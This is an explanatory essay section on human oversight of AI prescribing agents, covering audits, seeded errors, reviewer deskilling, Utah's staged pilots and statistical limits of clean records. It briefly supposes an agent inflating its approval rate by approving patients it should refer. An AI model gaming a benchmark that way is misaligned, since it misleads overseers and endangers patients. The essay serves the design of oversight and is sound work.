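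*From Algorithm to Bedside* also suggests monitoring time to action, the number of alerts, further tests, changes of treatment and patient outcomes. These measures help detect problems with the arrangement as a whole, but they cannot show whether a particular approval was right.

### Auditing past decisions

In a retrospective audit, someone who took no part in a decision judges it again later. The sample should be random and include approvals as well as overrides. An audit of complaints alone will miss patients who never learned that their prescription was wrong.

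The main threat to an audit is hindsight, because an auditor who knows that the patient bled will find the warning signs obvious. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audits the decisions of clinical AI systems, has a good procedure for avoiding this. Annotators first see an error with only the evidence available when it happened. They judge whether it needed correcting and can write their own correction before they see a model's draft. The software unlocks the draft only after they have locked their other judgments, so it can't influence those judgments. A senior reviewer then checks a random 10% of the remaining items. Before the formal work began, all ten annotators also rated the same 50 errors to find out how far they agreed. A hospital should copy this test of agreement, because if two auditors often disagree about the same prescription, a change in the audited error rate may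 only reflect who did the audit that month.

An audit that relies on the same record as the original review will also miss anything the record leaves out. The auditor will find no warfarin in the record of the patient with the urinary infection, and will pass the prescription as safe. The clinic therefore needs to check what happened afterwards in at least some of the sampled cases, using pharmacy data, hospital admissions and calls to patients.

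Audits also come after the fact, and *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that a hospital can't rely on them or on users' complaints to ensure quality. The paper combines controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians and technical monitoring in one system. This shows that continuous monitoring is feasible, but it doesn't solve the problem of inattentive reviewers, who give no feedback.

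### Planting errors among real cases

In a seeded-error check, the clinic places a draft with a deliberate mistake among the real ones and records whether the doctor catches it. This is the only one of these checks where the clinic knows the right answer in advance.

Airports have done this for decades under the name threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag, or shows an entirely invented bag. Whether the screener presses the alarm or misses the threat, the machine then displays a message that it was fake. Managers get a detection rate, and screeners get practice at finding things they might otherwise never see.

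There is good evidence that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when the same images were read as a test set, half of which showed cancer.

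Given the second study's results, a hospital that tests its doctors on a set full of wrong drafts will probably overestimate how many they catch in routine work.

It is less certain whether planted threats help people find real ones. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection in later periods when targets were rare. Airports can't easily confirm this because nobody knows how many real weapons get through. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, although the screeners' agency used threat image projection. Those tests covered body scanners and pat-downs as well as bags, so they don't show that the fake images were useless, only that a checkpoint can fail as a whole even if one step is measured every day.

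In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended pooling data to get large enough samples and using a large library of realistic threats that accounts for how hard each one is to see. Both points apply to the clinic. If every seeded draft contains a tenfold overdose, doctors will learn to look for overdoses, and the detection rate will rise even though they miss the warfarin error.

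The sample a clinic needs follows from a standard formula. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

If doctors catch about 80% of seeded errors and the clinic wants to know that rate to within 10 percentage points, it needs to seed about 62 errors (*n* = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01). For a margin of 5 points, it would need about 246.

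At a realistic rate of one seeded error in every 100 drafts, a doctor who reviews 40 drafts a day needs 155 working days to see 62 seeded errors. By then the agent will probably have had an update. Ten doctors together would see that many in about 16 days, but a pooled catch rate of 80% could mean that eight of them catch everything and two catch nothing. A clinic can use the pooled rate to judge the screen and the workload, but should be slow to judge any one doctor by it.

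A doctor could score 100% by rejecting every draft, so the clinic should also track how many drafts the doctor rejects or makes wrong after independent experts have confirmed them as correct.

The pharmacy's software should block a seeded prescription even if the doctor approves it, and the seeded prescription must not delay the patient's real one. The clinic must also keep seeded drafts out of the agent's training data.

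### Watching the people who review

These checks put the reviewers under surveillance. Logs of every click, pause and missed error can reveal a dangerous workload, but a manager can also use them to discipline the slowest doctor, and a patient's lawyer may ask for the miss rate of the doctor being sued. Clinicians have good reason to resist this logging if it starts before anyone has agreed how the data will be used.

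Doctors can also game these checks. If the hospital sets a minimum review time, they will leave drafts open while they do something else. If it wants an override rate of at least 3%, they will make a few harmless wording changes. Doctors who recognise a seeded draft may tell their colleagues if they think the test is a trap.

The best protection is to use these figures mainly to fix the review process. If eight doctors out of ten miss the same seeded interaction, the screen is probably at fault. The hospital can send individual results privately to each doctor and involve a supervisor only after a large and repeated gap. It should put these limits in writing with staff before it begins, and it should never base pay on any of these figures. This approach makes a single careless reviewer somewhat harder to find, but it gives people less reason to distort the figures.

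### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Even accurate figures may worsen if doctors gradually lose the ability to do the task. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths.

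The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A fall of a fifth within three months is alarming if AI caused it. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI, so doctors may have been busier and more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

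Another of the study's figures supports these doubts. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. AI usually raises detection in trials. Either the doctors lost so much skill in three months that AI couldn't make up for it, or something about the patients or the working conditions had made adenomas harder to find or less common. The second explanation is at least as plausible. The *JAMA* essay is therefore too confident in treating deskilling among endoscopists as "already documented", in Medical Economics' words. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI for a year and then tested everyone without it would provide much stronger evidence.

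Later evidence is stronger on learning than on forgetting. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%. The participants were mostly junior and took the quiz straight after the task, so the result is weak evidence about experienced physicians, but it is a good reason to worry about a trainee who has never prescribed without a draft. Mitchell and colleagues make the same distinction, warning that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills that an overseer needs.

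Older research on pilots suggests which skills fade first. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, working out what came next and noticing failed instruments. If doctors are similar, one who relies on an agent will still be able to write a prescription in five years, but she may be worse at the reviewer's job of noticing when a patient's story doesn't fit the diagnosis.

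### Practice, rotation and breaks

The obvious remedy is to do some of the work without AI. The clinic might turn off AI drafting one day in ten, so each doctor writes about 40 prescriptions a fortnight from scratch. This also gives the clinic a current measure of how well doctors do alone and keeps enough people in practice to take over if the agent fails.

But if the agent improves prescribing, patients who come on that day get worse care. The clinic can avoid most of this harm by letting the agent check the doctor's finished order and warn about dangerous errors. Where even that is too risky, doctors can work through simulated cases instead, though these give them less practice in questioning patients. Practice should concentrate on the decisions that reviewers have to judge, since a doctor gains little from calculating doses by hand once a month.

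Rotation means moving people between reviewing drafts and doing the clinical work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and setting routines that preserve their skill. A doctor who spends the morning with patients also hears about the new pharmacy nearby whose records the agent can't read. Rotation reduces efficiency somewhat, and it fails if a hospital hires full-time reviewers who do no clinical work.

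Breaks help doctors stay attentive during a shift. European aviation rules have normally limited screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray reading. Nobody has established a similar limit for reviewing prescriptions. The clinic could find its own by comparing how many seeded errors doctors catch in the first and last half hour of a session, although it would need to pool several months of data to detect anything smaller than a large drop.

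There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies helps people oversee AI agents. They are easy enough to try anyway, and a hospital that already measures detection can find out whether they help.

### Utah's two pilots

Utah has set out more explicitly than most places when human review may become lighter. Nolla Health's AI, which began prescribing for acne in the state on 5 October 2026, can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) describes three stages of review: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

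The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes somewhat stricter terms for such pilots. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are facts that should block a prescription, such as pregnancy, an age under 18 or severe acne. The last stage requires a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases and immediate review of any reported harm or clinical disagreement. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. The requirement of "hundreds of cases" is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients, and the stricter reading is safer.

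Doctronic's renewals began earlier, so more is known about them. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, which the state thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The benefits were not yet backed by robust evidence, only by anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and thorough history-taking.

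Because a physician was still authorising every request, the clean record shows only that the AI and the physician together had caused no known serious harm. To judge the AI alone, the state would need to know how many renewals the physicians stopped, and what would have happened to the patients if those renewals had gone through. The company's risk ratings are a start, but someone independent should assign them.

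The Utah Medical Licensing Board complained partly that it learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. The state answered within a day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every renewal, but kept the power to change or cancel it. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The state's answer was fair for the first phase, but it addressed the later phases much less. Those phases, in which most prescriptions would go out before a physician sees them, were the board's real concern. The board now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly.

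The agreement's weakest point is its benchmarks. The signed version lists what Doctronic must measure, including the AI's approval rate, its agreement with physicians and technical success, but the office sets no pass mark for any of them. Doctronic's published 91% on recommended renewals would fail the 95% agreement standard required of the acne pilots. Approval rate is also an odd benchmark for safety, since an agent can raise it by approving people it should refer. The state says its agreements give companies no incentive to escalate fewer cases, and dropping this benchmark would help make that true.

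The state has improved one requirement for advancing the pilot. At first, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications must reach 250 separately, and the office must still approve the move. On 1 December 2026, Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running. Under Utah's draft law, neither later review nor sampling would count as meaningful review, so both companies would still need a special agreement.

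### What a clean run proves

If an agent makes a serious error in a share *r* of cases, the chance that it makes none in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced *n* cases without a serious error less than one time in 20. For more than about 30 cases, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Cases in a row with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this would allow in 10,000 cases |
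|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but a clean run of 100 cases can't distinguish an excellent agent from one that seriously harms one patient in 50. The first gate is reasonable for acne creams, where the worst likely result is an irritated face, but even 500 cases would be too few for blood thinners.

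The table also shows why Utah was right to count each group of medications separately. If only ten of the first 250 renewals had been for drugs that prevent clots, a perfect record would have left the bound for those drugs at 26%. Similarly, no missed hard stops in 100 patients would be weak evidence if only five of them had a condition that should have blocked the prescription, because the bound on missing one would be 45%. The state could fix this cheaply by having testers pose as pregnant or under-age patients. Sixty such tests without a miss would bring the bound down to about 5%.

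These bounds assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 40% of them, a clean record in 500 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, rather than 0.6%. The clinic therefore can't interpret a gate until it knows the reviewers' detection rate, which is another reason to seed errors before loosening the review.

A company must also not keep repeating the test until the agent passes. An agent that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. With three attempts, its chance of doing so at least once is 75%. Errors from failed attempts should stay in the count unless the company has fixed their cause and shown that the fix works.

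The final stage, which checks only a sample of renewals, catches fewer errors than it appears to. If ten of a month's 1,000 renewals are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of missing all of them. With a 5% sample, the minimum Doctronic's agreement allows, the chance is about 60%. Sampling will still find a common fault within a few months, but it can't protect the first patients affected, so it suits drugs for which a mistake does little lasting harm.

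Too much caution can also harm patients. The *JAMA* essay cites a 2023 randomised trial in which patients reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, against more than 56 days under standard care. If an agent like that has been shown to work, requiring a physician to take part in every adjustment leaves patients with uncontrolled diabetes for weeks. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in medical AI, but the argument is still sound. Before full review starts, a hospital should decide what evidence will end it, or the review will continue out of habit.

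### When to tighten again

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes that each stage end in an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop, with monitoring that can prompt a reassessment or withdrawal at any time. It is safest to loosen the review only when a named person decides to, and to tighten it automatically when the figures cross a threshold set in advance, so that no one has to argue for slowing down when there is a backlog.

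*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* holds that material updates require renewed validation. For an agent, a material update can be a new model, a reworded instruction or a new drug database. After such an update, the agent's earlier error-free record no longer counts for the parts that changed. The clinic can first rerun several hundred old cases and look at every answer that changed. If none of these differences matters, a short return to full review may be enough.

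*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that an unmodified model can behave differently when patients, clinical practice, devices or coding systems change. When the clinic starts to treat patients from a nearby dialysis centre, their prescriptions should go back to the first stage, while other patients' prescriptions can stay at their current stage.

If a team that normally catches 80% of seeded errors catches 12 or fewer out of 20, something has probably gone wrong, since luck alone would produce that result only about 3% of the time. The clinic should then restrict the agent to safer drugs, cut each reviewer's workload or bring in a second reviewer with separate information until detection recovers. It should not switch to full review, because sending more drafts to reviewers who are already missing errors will make things worse.

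A single death that the agent plausibly caused should stop autonomous action immediately, as Utah's rules require, even if the average error rate still looks acceptable. The pause also has to cover similar cases at other clinics, because every clinic using the same version of the agent is exposed to the same fault.

Each of these responses depends on the hospital still having people to fall back on.

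### How far stages can carry over to the military

Armed forces can use the same staged approach where they learn the result quickly. A system that shoots down drones near a base leaves wreckage, radar tracks and witnesses. A force could first let the system recommend shots, then let it fire with a person able to stop it, and then extend the hours or area in which it operates. It could count errors at each stage, much as Utah does. The approach also suits agents that plan supply routes or translate intercepts, because someone finds out within days whether the trucks arrived or the translation was right.

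Strikes on people are different because the force may not be able to establish who was hit. If it carries out 500 strikes, can verify only 100 and finds no errors among them, the record supports an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, not 0.6%. Even 3% is too generous, because the strikes it can verify are mostly in places its own troops reached and so are not a random sample. A headquarters that counts every unverified strike as correct can meet any error threshold set for loosening the review.

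Enemies adapt, so the next 500 cases may not resemble the last 500. A clean run should therefore expire after a fixed period, or immediately if the enemy changes tactics or the unit moves to another front.

Seeded errors also need much more care. A false target among real proposals tests an officer's attention under real conditions, but if a radio link fails, the test could end in a real strike on a house, possibly with people inside. Forces should plant false targets only in exercises, or at an early stage of analysis where a separate system blocks them from reaching a weapon. An intelligence agency can seed errors more safely by adding a fabricated source to an analyst's draft and withdrawing it before anyone releases the assessment.

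This leaves less room to loosen review of lethal decisions because of a good record. A force can extend what an agent does in the air-defence case, and it can learn from near misses if it pools them, as the incident repository in the Senate committee's draft would allow. To do the same for an agent that marks people as hostile, it would first need investigators to visit the sites of a random sample of strikes, or at least check afterwards who lived there. Without those checks, it doesn't know the error rate on which it would have to base a later stage.
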